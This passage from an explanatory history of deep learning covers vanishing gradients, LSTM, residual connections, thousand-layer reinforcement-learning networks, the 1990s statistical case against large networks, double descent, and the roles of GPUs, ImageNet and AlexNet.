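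A layer with many units gives the signal many paths, and their contributions add up. But some are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. In a later article, *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, Hochreiter proved that in a network of n sigmoid units, the total signal shrinks exponentially if every weight is smaller than 4/n in size.

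### Memory and learning pull in opposite directions

*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) gave a reason to doubt that a better choice of weights could solve the training problem in recurrent networks. It used about the simplest possible memory task, in which a network must classify a sequence by its first few inputs and ignore the random noise that follows. One unit with a connection to itself can do this. If its activation function is tanh, a curve like the sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1, and the weight on the loop is above 1, the unit has one stable positive value and one stable negative value, so it can store a single yes or no.

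Bengio and colleagues trained this unit many times from different starting weights. With sequences of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded if the noise was strong or the starting weight was small. In a second test, they set the loop weight to 1.25 and trained only the first inputs. Even then, training almost always failed once the sequences became long.

They proved that this conflict is unavoidable for a network that stores information in stable states of this kind. The unit returns to a stable state after a small disturbance, which protects the memory from noise. But it also removes the effect of a small change to an early input, so the final output hardly depends on that change and the gradient is close to zero. With a loop weight of 1.25, the stable values are about 0.71 and −0.71, and each step near them multiplies a small change by 0.62. After 20 steps, about 0.00007 of the change is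 left.

Bengio and colleagues wrote that the result made training increasingly inefficient over longer spans, but not impossible, and that starting with short sequences could help. They also tried methods that don't follow the gradient. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result, solved all their test problems but took about ten times as long as the other methods. Near the end of the paper, they mentioned that deep networks without loops might have a related problem.

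### Keeping the product close to 1

Hochreiter's thesis already contained a chapter on units that would pass the error back at constant strength. He and Schmidhuber developed the idea into long short-term memory (LSTM), which they published in 1997. An LSTM cell keeps its old value and adds new information to it, whereas an ordinary unit calculates a new value from scratch. Each step back through the cell therefore multiplies the error by exactly 1, so the error keeps its strength even over a thousand steps.

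On its own, such a cell would also collect every irrelevant input. Gates, units with outputs between 0 and 1, multiply what goes into and out of the cell, so the network can learn to shut noise out. LSTM gets around the theorem of Bengio and colleagues because the stored value isn't a stable state in their sense, since nothing pulls it back after a disturbance. Instead, closed gates keep most disturbances away. Later versions added a gate that lets the cell forget. The factor at each step is then that gate's output, so a gate held at 0.99 preserves 37% of the signal over 100 steps.

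Hochreiter compared LSTM with older methods on sequences whose last symbol depended on the first. An older gradient method succeeded in up to 78% of runs with a gap of 4 steps, but never with a gap of 10. LSTM succeeded every time with a gap of 100, after about 5,000 sequences. On a harder version, it needed 30,000 sequences to learn to bridge 50 steps and only 49,000 to bridge about 1,000.

Another approach was to train one layer at a time. In 1991 Schmidhuber built a stack of recurrent networks, each of which learned to predict its next input and passed on only the inputs it had failed to predict. The higher networks received shorter sequences, so the gradient was a product of fewer factors. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), he calls this a first way of overcoming the vanishing gradient. But the method depends on the sequences being partly predictable, and in Hochreiter's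 comparison it succeeded in only 33% of runs with a gap of 100.

In 2006, Hinton and his colleagues popularized layer-by-layer pre-training for networks without loops. The first layer learns to model the inputs without any labels, the second learns to model the first layer's outputs, and so on. Each layer has its own target, so the error doesn't have to pass back through many layers. Backpropagation then adjusts the whole network using labels. The gradient for the early layers is still a long product, but those layers already respond to useful features and need only small corrections.

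Three other remedies act on the product directly. Scaled initialisation sets the size of the random starting weights according to the number of units in a layer. If each layer has 100 units and the slopes are 1, each step back adds up 100 terms with random signs, which typically multiplies the signal by √100, or 10, times the typical weight. Weights of about 0.1 therefore keep the signal steady. Over 20 layers, halving those weights would shrink the signal to about a millionth of its size, and doubling them would make it about a million times larger.

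Rectified units replace the sigmoid with max(0, x), which outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The slope is 1 for an active unit, so the activation function no longer shrinks the signal, however many layers it passes through. An inactive unit has a slope of 0 and blocks its path, but other paths usually remain open. Since about half the units are inactive at the start, the weights in the example above need to be around 0.14 instead of 0.1.

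Initialisation sets only the starting weights, which then change. Normalisation layers rescale the totals throughout training to keep their average and spread roughly the same. If a layer's weights become ten times too small, its totals vary a tenth as much as they should, and normalisation multiplies them by ten. It also multiplies the error signal by ten on its way back. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) credits scaled initialisation and normalisation with allowing networks with tens of layers to start learning.

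These remedies also explain why researchers first thought pre-training essential and later dropped it. Around 2006, deep networks usually failed to train from random starting weights but worked after pre-training, so researchers reasonably concluded that pre-training was necessary. The networks that failed, however, used sigmoid units and badly scaled weights. Once researchers had better starting weights, rectified units, more labelled examples and faster computers, backpropagation could train deep networks directly. The 2012 image-recognition network used no pre-training. In *Deep Learning* (2020), Schmidhuber counts two such moves from pre-training to learning from labels alone, one in 1991–95 and another in 2006–11. Pre-training is still valuable when labels are scarce, but the reason has little to do with vanishing gradients.

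### When extra layers raised the training error

By 2015, networks with 20 or 30 layers could learn, but adding more layers could make them less accurate. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), Kaiming He and three colleagues trained ordinary networks of different depths on small photographs in ten classes. The 56-layer network did worse than the 20-layer one on both the training examples and new ones. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a 34-layer network likewise had a higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout training.

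Overfitting can't explain the deeper network's higher training error, because overfitting lowers training error. A lack of expressive power can't explain it either, because the deeper network could match the shallower one's training error by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input on unchanged. Gradient descent didn't find those weights or any others that worked as well.

Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to explain why their very deep ordinary networks trained poorly, since the networks used normalisation and the gradients they measured were of a healthy size. They suspected that such networks learn exponentially slowly, but did not prove it.

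Residual connections made networks with many layers easier to train by adding a block's input to its output. If the input is h, an ordinary block computes F(h) and a residual block computes h + F(h). To pass its input on unchanged, a residual block only has to make F(h) zero, whereas an ordinary block has to learn to copy h. LSTM cells similarly add to their old value, and some recurrent networks of the 1990s already had delayed connections that gave the error a shorter path back through time.

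Residual connections also change each factor in the product from the slope of F to 1 plus that slope. If the slope is 0.1 in every block, ten ordinary blocks shrink the signal to a ten-billionth of its size, while ten residual blocks multiply it by 2.6. With slopes of −0.1, the residual blocks would still keep 35% of it.

With residual connections, the 34-layer network outperformed the 18-layer one by 2.8 percentage points and had a much lower training error. According to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), a 152-layer version left the correct class out of its top five predictions for only 4.49% of test photographs, a lower error rate than that of any earlier network.

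Residual connections did not always stop training from getting worse as layers were added. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compared simplified networks after a fixed amount of training. Going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss about 3.5 times worse for ordinary networks and 1.5 times worse for residual ones. The ordinary 44-layer network needed a learning rate ten times smaller than the others, which may account for part of the gap between ordinary and residual networks.

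### A thousand layers

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and seeing what happens, made little use of deep networks for another decade. Its networks usually had two to five layers, and several studies had found that adding more helped little or made performance worse. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks with up to 1,024 layers, using residual connections, normalisation and a smooth relative of the rectified unit.

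The simulated robots learned without rewards or demonstrations. One part of the system, the critic, learned to tell which situations an action leads towards, and another, the actor, learned to choose actions that the critic rated highly for a given goal. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance by 2 to 5 times on tasks with a robot arm, and by more than 50 times on some tasks with a simulated human body.

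Much of the improvement came in sudden jumps. With 4 layers, the simulated human fell over or threw itself at the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. In a maze with a wall in the way, it collapsed with 64 layers but learned to vault over the wall with 256. Doubling the depth from 4 to 8 layers also improved performance more than making the 4-layer network eight times as wide, although the wide network had far more weights.

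Wang and colleagues also tested whether depth helps by itself or by producing better experience to learn from. They had one network explore while two others, one deep and one shallow, learned from the data it collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the explorer was deep, but both did about equally badly when the explorer was shallow.

Some of the old instability remains at this depth. With 1,024 layers, the actor's loss exploded at the start of training, so the researchers limited the actor to 512 layers and used 1,024 only in the critic. Residual connections do not rule this out, since a signal that grows by 10% at each of a hundred layers still ends up nearly 14,000 times larger. Very deep networks also take a lot of computation to run, and a computer can't start on one layer until it has finished the previous one.

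Networks built from the same parts also stopped improving at 4 layers when trained with three other widely used reinforcement learning methods, and sometimes did worse with more layers. When Wang and colleagues trained their own system on a fixed set of recorded experience, without letting it explore, the 4-layer networks often had the highest success rate.

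## The statistical case against large networks

In the early 1990s, statisticians accepted that backpropagation could fit a network to its training examples, but argued that a network flexible enough for a hard task would need more examples than anyone could collect. Better training methods could not answer this objection. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat set out the argument at length in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992) and tested it on handwritten digits.

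### Bias and variance

Suppose three shoppers each taste a different set of mangoes and train the same kind of network on them. For one new mango the right output is 0.6, but the networks give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their average is 0.7, which is 0.1 too high. This systematic error is the bias (not the bias that a unit adds to its total), and its square is 0.01. The outputs also differ from one another, and their average squared distance from 0.7, the variance, is 0.027. The squared bias and the variance add up to 0.037, the average squared error of the three networks.

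They always add up in this way. Let g be the right output, f the output of a network trained on a random training set, and m the average of f over all possible training sets. Then

(f − g)² = (f − m)² + (m − g)² + 2(f − m)(m − g).

In the last term, m − g is the same for every training set, and f − m averages to zero because m is the average of f. So the term vanishes on averaging, which leaves

average squared error = variance + squared bias.

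If the labels are noisy, g is the average label, and the noise adds a further amount that no method can remove.

A network with one hidden unit can represent few functions, so its bias is usually high. Adding hidden units lowers the bias, but Geman and colleagues argued that it also raises the variance, because a versatile machine is "necessarily sensitive to the idiosyncrasies of the particular data" used to train it. They agreed that with unlimited examples, a network that grew slowly enough would approach the best possible performance on any task. But they thought a large enough training set for complex perceptual tasks "exists only in theory".

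They did not object to using networks for easier problems. A lender with about 20 facts on each applicant and records of many thousands of past loans could reasonably train one. But no realistic training set would cover characters written in every style, at every size and in every light. A network would therefore have to extrapolate, and they saw no reason to expect it to do so correctly.

### The digit experiments

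Geman and colleagues used 1,200 digits written by 12 people, each a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels. The digits were fairly easy to read, so they made the task harder by flipping each pixel with a probability of 20%. For most network sizes, they trained 50 networks, each on a different selection of 200 digits, and tested them all on 600 others. They then estimated both bias and variance by comparing the 50 networks.

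With four hidden units, the error on new digits was lowest after about 100 training steps. After that, the fit to the training digits kept improving, but the variance rose by more than the bias fell. Larger networks, with up to 24 hidden units, had less bias. Their variance mostly increased with size, but dipped at the largest sizes. Even with the best stopping point for each size, the lowest error corresponded to misreading roughly 40% of the new digits.

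Another experiment, on the clean digits, compared the networks with a nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a digit by the labels of the training digits most similar to it. When similarity meant the number of matching pixels, the method did about as well as the networks. It did much better when similarity depended on how far one digit had to be shifted or bent to match the other.

Geman and colleagues concluded that the feedforward networks of the time were "largely inadequate" for difficult problems in perception, whatever hardware ran them. They thought that designers would have to build in the important generalisations, and that finding the right representation was a more fundamental problem than learning. They cited LeCun's postal-code reader as one of the networks that did better because their design was constrained.

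The experiments support this view of representation better than they support the pessimism about size. They used only 200 corrupted digits, while the postal-code reader had about 7,300 clean ones, and a network with 24 hidden units isn't large.

### Capacity bounds and support vector machines

Learning theory seemed to support the same conclusion. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures a method's flexibility as the largest number of points that it can classify in every possible way. A threshold unit with two inputs can produce all eight labellings of three points that don't lie on a line. There is no set of four points for which it can produce every labelling, so its VC dimension is 3. For the corners of a square, XOR is one of the labellings it can't produce. Networks with more weights generally have a higher VC dimension.

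A related bound is easier to calculate. If training picks one of M possible functions, then with 95% probability its error rate on new examples exceeds its training error by at most

√((ln M + 3) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples. The largest network of Geman and colleagues had 6,418 weights. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, M is 2 to the power of 32 × 6,418, and keeping the gap below ten percentage points takes about 7 million examples.

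Bounds like this are loose because they hold for every possible kind of data and for whichever function training produces. Geman and colleagues called the sample sizes "prohibitively large" and accepted that tighter analysis might reduce them. But they thought a method that assumed almost nothing about its task would always need a great many examples.

Support vector machines, which Vapnik and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, came with a more useful guarantee. Like a perceptron, a support vector machine computes a thresholded weighted sum of fixed features. Among all the planes that separate the two classes, it chooses the one with the widest margin, which is the distance from the plane to the nearest example. If every example's feature vector has length at most L and the margin is γ, the relevant capacity is at most about (L/γ)², however many features there are. With L = 1 and γ =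 0.1, this bound is about 100, even with a million features. The perceptron convergence theorem limits the number of corrections by the same expression.

The training problem for support vector machines has no bad local minima, so two people with the same data and settings get the same classifier. This gave cautious engineers a good reason to prefer them. However, somebody had to choose the features, or an equivalent measure of similarity, in advance. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues note in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) that support vector machines often work very well when the classes separate cleanly, but that otherwise the user must tune the penalty for errors.

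The guarantee for support vector machines also weakened the case against large networks. If a classifier with a million features can avoid overfitting, the number of adjustable weights is a poor measure of the risk. In 1996 Peter Bartlett proved a comparable result for neural networks. The number of examples they need depends on the size of the weights and the number of layers, but hardly on the number of weights.

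### Large networks that should have failed

Some practitioners had already noticed that large networks overfitted less than expected. In 1991 Martin and Pittman, who were training networks to read hand-printed letters and digits, found "only marginal and inconsistent indications" that restricting a network's capacity helped.

Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, tested how network size affects generalization. They generated labels with a network that had ten hidden units, then trained networks of different sizes on those labels. Ten hidden units were therefore enough for a perfect score. But with 2,000 training examples, networks with 40 hidden units had the lowest average error on both the training examples and new ones.

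They also trained networks to recognise ten people from five photographs each. The smallest network had 7,810 weights and the largest 18,210, or 364 for every training photograph. The largest did best on new photographs, although the researchers used no technique to prevent overfitting. Training all the networks for twice as long made little difference.

Lawrence and colleagues thought the larger networks did better because they were easier to train, and expected the advantage to disappear if the small networks ever reached their best possible weights. They still favored solutions with as few weights as possible.

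In 2000, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles reported a broader test in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*. They trained networks with 2 to 800 hidden units on seven problems, including NETtalk's pronunciation task and steering a car from camera images, with only 100 to 1,000 training examples for each. They stopped training when performance on new examples was best. Networks that were too large did worse on only three of the seven problems, and the loss was small. A network slightly too small usually performed worse than one far too large.

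To find out why, they compared an 800-unit network during training with the best versions of smaller networks. Its outputs were closest first to those of the 10-unit network, then the 25-unit, then the 50-unit. The large network started with small weights, which can express only fairly simple functions, and needed many updates to develop large ones. Stopping training early therefore gave much the same result as choosing a smaller network.

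The result depended on the training method. On one simple curve-fitting problem, a faster method called conjugate gradient reached a lower training error than backpropagation but overfitted much more. Capacity bounds can't account for this difference, because they depend on what a network could represent and not on how training sets its weights.

### What random labels showed

These studies used small networks and often stopped training early, so a critic could still argue that a large network trained until it made no errors on its training data would fail on new data. A standard statistics textbook warned that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly", as Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*.

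The random-label experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, described in the first section, made this position hard to defend. Their network fitted all 50,000 training photographs with either true or random labels, but did well on new photographs only when trained on the true labels. Any measure of capacity based on the ability to fit arbitrary labels has the same value in both cases, and the resulting bound allows an error rate of up to 100% on new photographs.

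The capacity theorems remain correct, since an upper limit of 100% on the error rate always holds. The mistake was inferring that a network able to fit noise would behave as if its training data were noise. Geman and colleagues had made a similar inference when they wrote that a versatile machine must be sensitive to chance features of its data. But sensitivity also depends on which of the many possible solutions training selects.

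### Which solution training selects

A linear unit with two weights can fit a single training example in many ways. If the inputs are 1 and 2 and the label is 5, weights of 5 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do 3 and 1, or −5 and 5. Gradient descent starting with both weights at zero changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the second weight is always twice the first, and training ends at 1 and 2. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the perfect ones.

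Hastie and colleagues prove that the same is true of any least-squares problem if the steps are small enough. The loss has no term that favors small weights, so researchers call the preference for them an implicit bias. This bias matters because fitting noise usually takes larger weights than fitting a regular pattern.

For networks with hidden layers, the preference is much harder to describe, and gradient descent may not be its only source. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew all of a network's weights at random, again and again, until they found a set with a low loss. These networks did about as well on new examples as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent. This suggests that among the sets of weights that fit real data, those that work well on new examples may greatly outnumber those that don't.

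### Error that rises and then falls

Textbooks described error on new examples as a U-shaped curve, which falls as a model grows and then rises as it starts to overfit. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and three colleagues drew attention to a second fall. In their experiments with small neural networks and several other methods, error peaked roughly where the model became just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, and then fell again. They called this pattern double descent. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues then published a prominent study of it in deep networks.

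Researchers had observed double descent before it had that name. Wilson traces it to a 1989 paper by the physicist Manfred Opper and colleagues, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) credits Robert Duin with the first similar curves on real data. Geman and colleagues may also have seen it early, when variance dipped in their largest networks, though they attributed the dip to incomplete training.

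Least squares shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are n = 100 examples, p features that vary independently with a normal distribution and a variance of 1, and label noise that also has a variance of 1. The correct answer is a weighted sum of all p features. If several solutions fit perfectly, the method takes the one with the smallest squared weights. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give an exact formula for this case:

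- variance = p / (n − p − 1) when p is at most 98
- variance = n / (p − n − 1) when p is at least 102

With 50 features, the variance is 50/49, or about 1.0. With 95, it is 95/4, or about 24. From 99 to 101 features, it is infinite, and with 1,000 it is 100/899, or about 0.11.

With 100 features, exactly one set of weights fits all the examples, and it has to fit the noise too, even if this takes enormous weights. With 1,000 features, many sets of weights fit all the examples, and the smallest one spreads the noise thinly over all the weights.

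But as the variance falls, the bias rises. A hundred examples determine the weights along at most 100 independent directions, and the smallest solution is zero along all the others. This adds a squared bias of r²(1 − n/p), where r² is the sum of the squared true weights. At 1,000 features, this is 0.9r². In the table, r² is 5 and the noise in the new labels is left out.

| Features | Variance | Squared bias | Total |
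|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 95 | 23.75 | 0 | 23.75 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.50 | 3.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 4.50 | 4.61 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 5, so the model with 1,000 features has learned very little. Double descent alone is therefore not a reason to prefer large models.

The same formula shows that extra data can increase the error. With 95 features and 50 examples, the total error is about 3.5. Doubling the examples to 100 moves the model next to the peak and raises the error to 23.75. A penalty on large weights, tuned to the problem, removes the peak.

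### When the larger model wins

In the table, each new feature adds an unknown weight, so the problem gets harder as the model grows. Belkin and colleagues also consider a fixed problem with 100 weak features, 40 examples and little noise, in which the model uses a random selection of the features. Among models with at most 40 features, the best uses none and has an error of 1.04, including the noise in new labels. Using all 100 reduces the error to 0.67. But if somebody knows which features matter most and adds those first, the best model has at most 40 features.

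Hastie and colleagues analyse a case closer to photographs, in which a few hidden factors determine both the features and the answer. Each feature is a noisy measurement of those factors, much as thousands of pixels depend on the position of one face, so an extra feature adds information about them. For natural choices of the settings, the error beyond the peak keeps falling as features are added, and the perfect fit with the smallest weights does best.

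These models have fixed features, whereas a neural network learns its own. Hastie and colleagues say that the two correspond exactly only when a network is so large that training barely changes its weights. Their results show that a model can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise well, but not how much of a real network's success this explains.

### Whether existing theory was enough

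Wilson argues that none of this required a new theory, because other methods show the same effects. A polynomial of order 150, with a heavier penalty on its higher powers, fits simple data smoothly but can still fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, a statistical method with no hidden layers to train, reproduces the results of the experiment with partly random labels, using the same photographs as Zhang and colleagues.

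The theory Wilson has in mind slightly changes the bound given earlier. Instead of counting equally, each of the M functions gets a probability P, which is set before anyone sees the data and is higher for simpler functions. The bound for the chosen function then contains ln(1/P) in place of ln M. A huge network can have a good guarantee if training ends at a function with a short description, such as a small compressed file. Versions of this idea go back to the 1980s and 1990s.

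This condition is hard to meet. With 50,000 examples, the simple bound guarantees a gap below ten percentage points only if the description fits in about 180 bytes, while 1.65 million weights normally take up 6.6 million bytes. More refined bounds are much tighter. Wilson cites one that guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% for a network with millions of weights on the dataset Zhang and colleagues used.

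Wilson is right that the critics of the 1990s relied on the wrong part of the theory, and some of their contemporaries knew it. In 1995 David MacKay described fitting more parameters than data points as common practice among Bayesian statisticians. But the bound applies to a network after training, once somebody has measured how well it compresses. It does not explain why training finds compressible solutions. Nor does it explain why larger networks often compress better, which Wilson calls a "fascinating open question". Researchers can use the old theory to certify that a particular large network will generalise, but it would not have given them a reason to expect this in 1992.

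### What is still true

The split of error into bias and variance is an identity, so it holds for every network. Large networks can still overfit, especially with noisy labels or near the peak in test error, and the second descent doesn't always reach a lower error than the first. Geman and colleagues were also right that hard perceptual tasks need many examples, though they did not foresee how large datasets would become.

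The advice to build in structure served the field well for decades. Suppose a layer detects one local pattern at every position in a 100-by-100-pixel picture. If each of its 10,000 units has a separate weight for every pixel, the layer has 100 million weights. In a convolutional layer, all the units share the same small set of weights, so a detector that covers 5 by 5 pixels needs only 25 weights and a bias term. An edge looks the same wherever it appears, so this restriction greatly reduces variance and adds little bias. LeCun's digit reader and the 2012 image-recognition network both used convolutional layers.

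But designers don't have to impose such structure rigidly. In work that Wilson describes, networks merely biased toward a symmetry often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and did much better when the data followed the symmetry only approximately. Vision transformers lack most of the built-in structure of convolutional networks, yet after training they can respond more consistently than convolutional networks to shifted pictures.

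Geman and colleagues saw no reason to expect adjustable sigmoid units to do significantly better than other flexible methods. But their own best results came from a better, hand-designed measure of similarity between digits, and a network's hidden layers can learn such a measure. Wilson gives the example of judging which way a face is turned. Two photographs may differ in almost every pixel but need nearly the same answer. A method that compares raw pixels will treat them as far apart, but a trained network can place them close together in its later layers.

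## Too little data and too little computing power

In 1992, Geman and colleagues assumed that nobody would ever collect enough examples for the hardest problems in perception. Researchers at the time typically trained networks on a few thousand small images, which took days on the computers they had, and judged neural networks by the results.

Comparisons made with too little data or computing power can mislead. For example, after training on a thousand photographs of animals, one recognition method might get 40% of new photographs wrong and another 50%. After a million, the first might improve to 35% and the second to 10%. A researcher with only a thousand photographs would reasonably choose the first method and report that the second is inferior. That is correct for a thousand photographs, but the researcher couldn't tell from the results that the ranking would reverse with more.

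### Hinton's diagnosis

Hinton thought something like this had happened to backpropagation. In *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, the slides for his 2012 course, he, Srivastava and colleagues write that most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. The popular explanation was that it could not make good use of several hidden layers, except in convolutional networks, and that it worked badly in recurrent networks. Support vector machines performed better, took less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a "much fancier theory".

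The slides then list what Hinton considered the real reasons. Computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and deep networks were too small and started from badly chosen weights.

Most of the popular explanation accurately described what researchers saw. Hinton tried to explain those observations with his list, which includes a fault of method, badly chosen starting weights, as well as limited resources. He had also spent his career defending neural networks. He had not entirely dropped the older diagnosis, and in the next lecture of the course he still warns that backpropagation can get stuck in poor local optima in deep networks.

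The lecture also explains why support vector machines could genuinely outperform neural networks in the 1990s and fall behind them later. When a task has fewer than about a hundred inputs, a lot of noise and a simple underlying pattern, the main difficulty is to avoid mistaking noise for structure. Images and speech have many more inputs and a lot of complicated structure, so the main difficulty is representing that structure well. Hinton called support vector machines a "clever reincarnation of Perceptrons" because their fixed features cannot adapt to such structure.

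In 1995 Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Laboratories, bet Vapnik that by 2000 there would be a theory explaining why large networks trained with backpropagation did well on large datasets. Vapnik disagreed, and bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Both predictions were wrong, and Hinton commented that the limitation had been practical, not theoretical.

### The cost of one training run

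The number of operations needed to train a network is roughly the number per example, times the number of examples, times the number of passes through them. In the forward pass, each connection needs one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass needs two more of each, one pair to send the error signal back and one to find the slope of the error with respect to the weight. The total is about six operations per connection for each example.

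The 2012 image-recognition network from earlier sections is known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it in Toronto with Ilya Sutskever and Hinton. The table compares it with LeCun's postal-code reader. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that AlexNet was trained with about 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs. The number of connections comes from slides that Krizhevsky and colleagues made for that year's contest.

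| | Digit reader, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 64,000 | 630 million |
| Operations per image | 384,000 | 3.8 billion |
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million |
| Passes | 23 | 90 |
| Total operations | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 4.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Training time | 3 days | about a week |

Training AlexNet took about 6 million times as many operations as training LeCun's network. At roughly 250,000 useful operations per second, LeCun's workstation would have needed about 52,000 years to train AlexNet. LeCun also lacked as much data as AlexNet used. AlexNet had about 165 times as many training images, each with 150,528 input numbers instead of 256.

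### Computing power from video games

The weighted sums within one layer don't depend on each other, so a computer with enough processors could calculate them all at once. An ordinary processor works through most of them in sequence. A graphics processor, or GPU, suits neural networks better because its many small processors, which draw different parts of a video game's picture at the same time, can also calculate many of these sums at the same time.

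Until 2007, programming a GPU for anything other than graphics meant expressing the calculation as a series of drawing operations. Nvidia, the main manufacturer, then released CUDA, a system for writing ordinary programs for its cards. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, had weather simulation and oil exploration in mind. Understanding AI reports that investors disliked the expense and that Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008. In 2009 Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's cards. He then asked the company for a free card, but it refused.

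Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, measured how much a graphics card could speed up layer-by-layer pre-training. The main difficulty was moving numbers on and off the card. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers took about 20 milliseconds, but the arithmetic took only 0.5% of that time. So they kept all the weights on the card and sent over the training examples in large batches.

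Training a network with 45 million weights on a million examples then took 29 minutes, compared with more than a day on a dual-core processor. The largest speed-up was about 70-fold, but networks made of many small, overlapping pieces trained only about 10 times faster. A network with 100 million weights took around a day to train instead of several weeks. The published networks of this kind that Raina and colleagues listed for comparison had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights.

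They also pointed out that slow training can make a good model look bad. In spelling correction and word prediction, simple models had outperformed newer, more complex ones because the simple models could learn from far more text.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used a GPU to test the long-standing belief that ordinary deep networks worked no better than shallow ones because of the vanishing gradient. Nobody had published results showing whether large plain networks did not work at all on the standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits or just needed more training, partly because a single run could take months.

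Cireşan and colleagues trained plain networks with two to nine hidden layers, without pre-training, convolutional layers or rectified units. They slightly rotated, stretched or bent every digit before each pass so that the networks rarely received the same image twice. The best network, with 12 million weights, misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. More complicated methods had previously reached 0.39%. Training took 114.5 hours on a graphics card that ran backpropagation 40 times faster than the computer's ordinary processor, which would have needed about half a year.

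So on digits, at least, longer training could partly make up for a vanishing gradient. The deformed digits also acted as extra data, however, so the experiment did not test computing power alone. More depth did not always help, since the network with nine hidden layers did worse than the best one, which had five but more weights.

Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. They estimated that computing power per euro grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. AlexNet's two graphics cards were about 2.7 million times as fast as LeCun's 1989 workstation. At that rate of growth, a machine from 1999 comparable to LeCun's would have been 2,700 to 27,000 times too slow, which agrees well with Hinton's "thousands".

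### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision specialist, worked on the shortage of data. As a doctoral student she had built Caltech 101, a collection of 9,000 photographs in 101 categories, and checked the images herself over a few months. Other researchers began using it to compare their programs, and Li noticed that programs tended to perform better with larger and more varied training sets.

In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, by then at Princeton, set out to build ImageNet, a collection of images covering nearly every kind of object people encounter. She had been struck by an estimate that an average person recognises about 30,000 kinds. She started with WordNet, a database of 140,000 words, and kept some 22,000 nouns for things that can be counted. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far" and that the trick was to grow with her field. Li later said that before ImageNet "people did not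 believe in data", and many colleagues doubted that the programs of the day would benefit from so many images.

Li first planned to pay students to choose and label the photographs, until she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay, cut that to two years. When ImageNet was ready in 2009, it was presented in a poster session at the main computer vision conference.

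Li then turned part of it into an annual contest with 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the error of the first winner, in 2010, as 28.2%. The 2011 winner reduced it only to 25.8%, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Both winners used support vector machines. Fewer teams entered the second year, and Li began to wonder whether her critics had been right.

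### AlexNet

AlexNet entered the ImageNet contest in 2012 and had an error of 16.4%. The runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%. The 15.3% often reported for AlexNet is from an entry that also used ImageNet photographs from outside the contest. The 16.4% came from averaging the predictions of five similar networks, and a single one had an error of 18.2%.

AlexNet had 60 million weights in eight layers and ran on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards made for gamers. Li said that most people in her field had thought of neural networks as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". She had been one of the few to bet on data, though she had hardly been thinking about neural networks at the time.

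Neural networks won every later contest. The winner's error rate was 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers ended the classification contest. *Introduction to Computer Vision* puts a trained person's error rate at about 5%.

### Resources or method

The ImageNet contest is good evidence that data alone weren't enough. All the teams in 2012 had the same labelled photographs, yet AlexNet's error was almost ten percentage points lower than its nearest rival's. The training set stayed roughly the same until 2017, so most of the later improvement must also have come from better methods and more computing power.

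Krizhevsky and colleagues tested which parts of AlexNet mattered by changing them one at a time. Removing any of the middle layers raised the error rate of the network's first guess by about 2 percentage points. The top-5 error rose by 1.2 points when they halved the number of feature detectors in each convolutional layer, so that the network fitted on one graphics card, and by the same amount when they left out a step that rescaled the outputs of neighbouring units. No single change accounts for much of AlexNet's lead.

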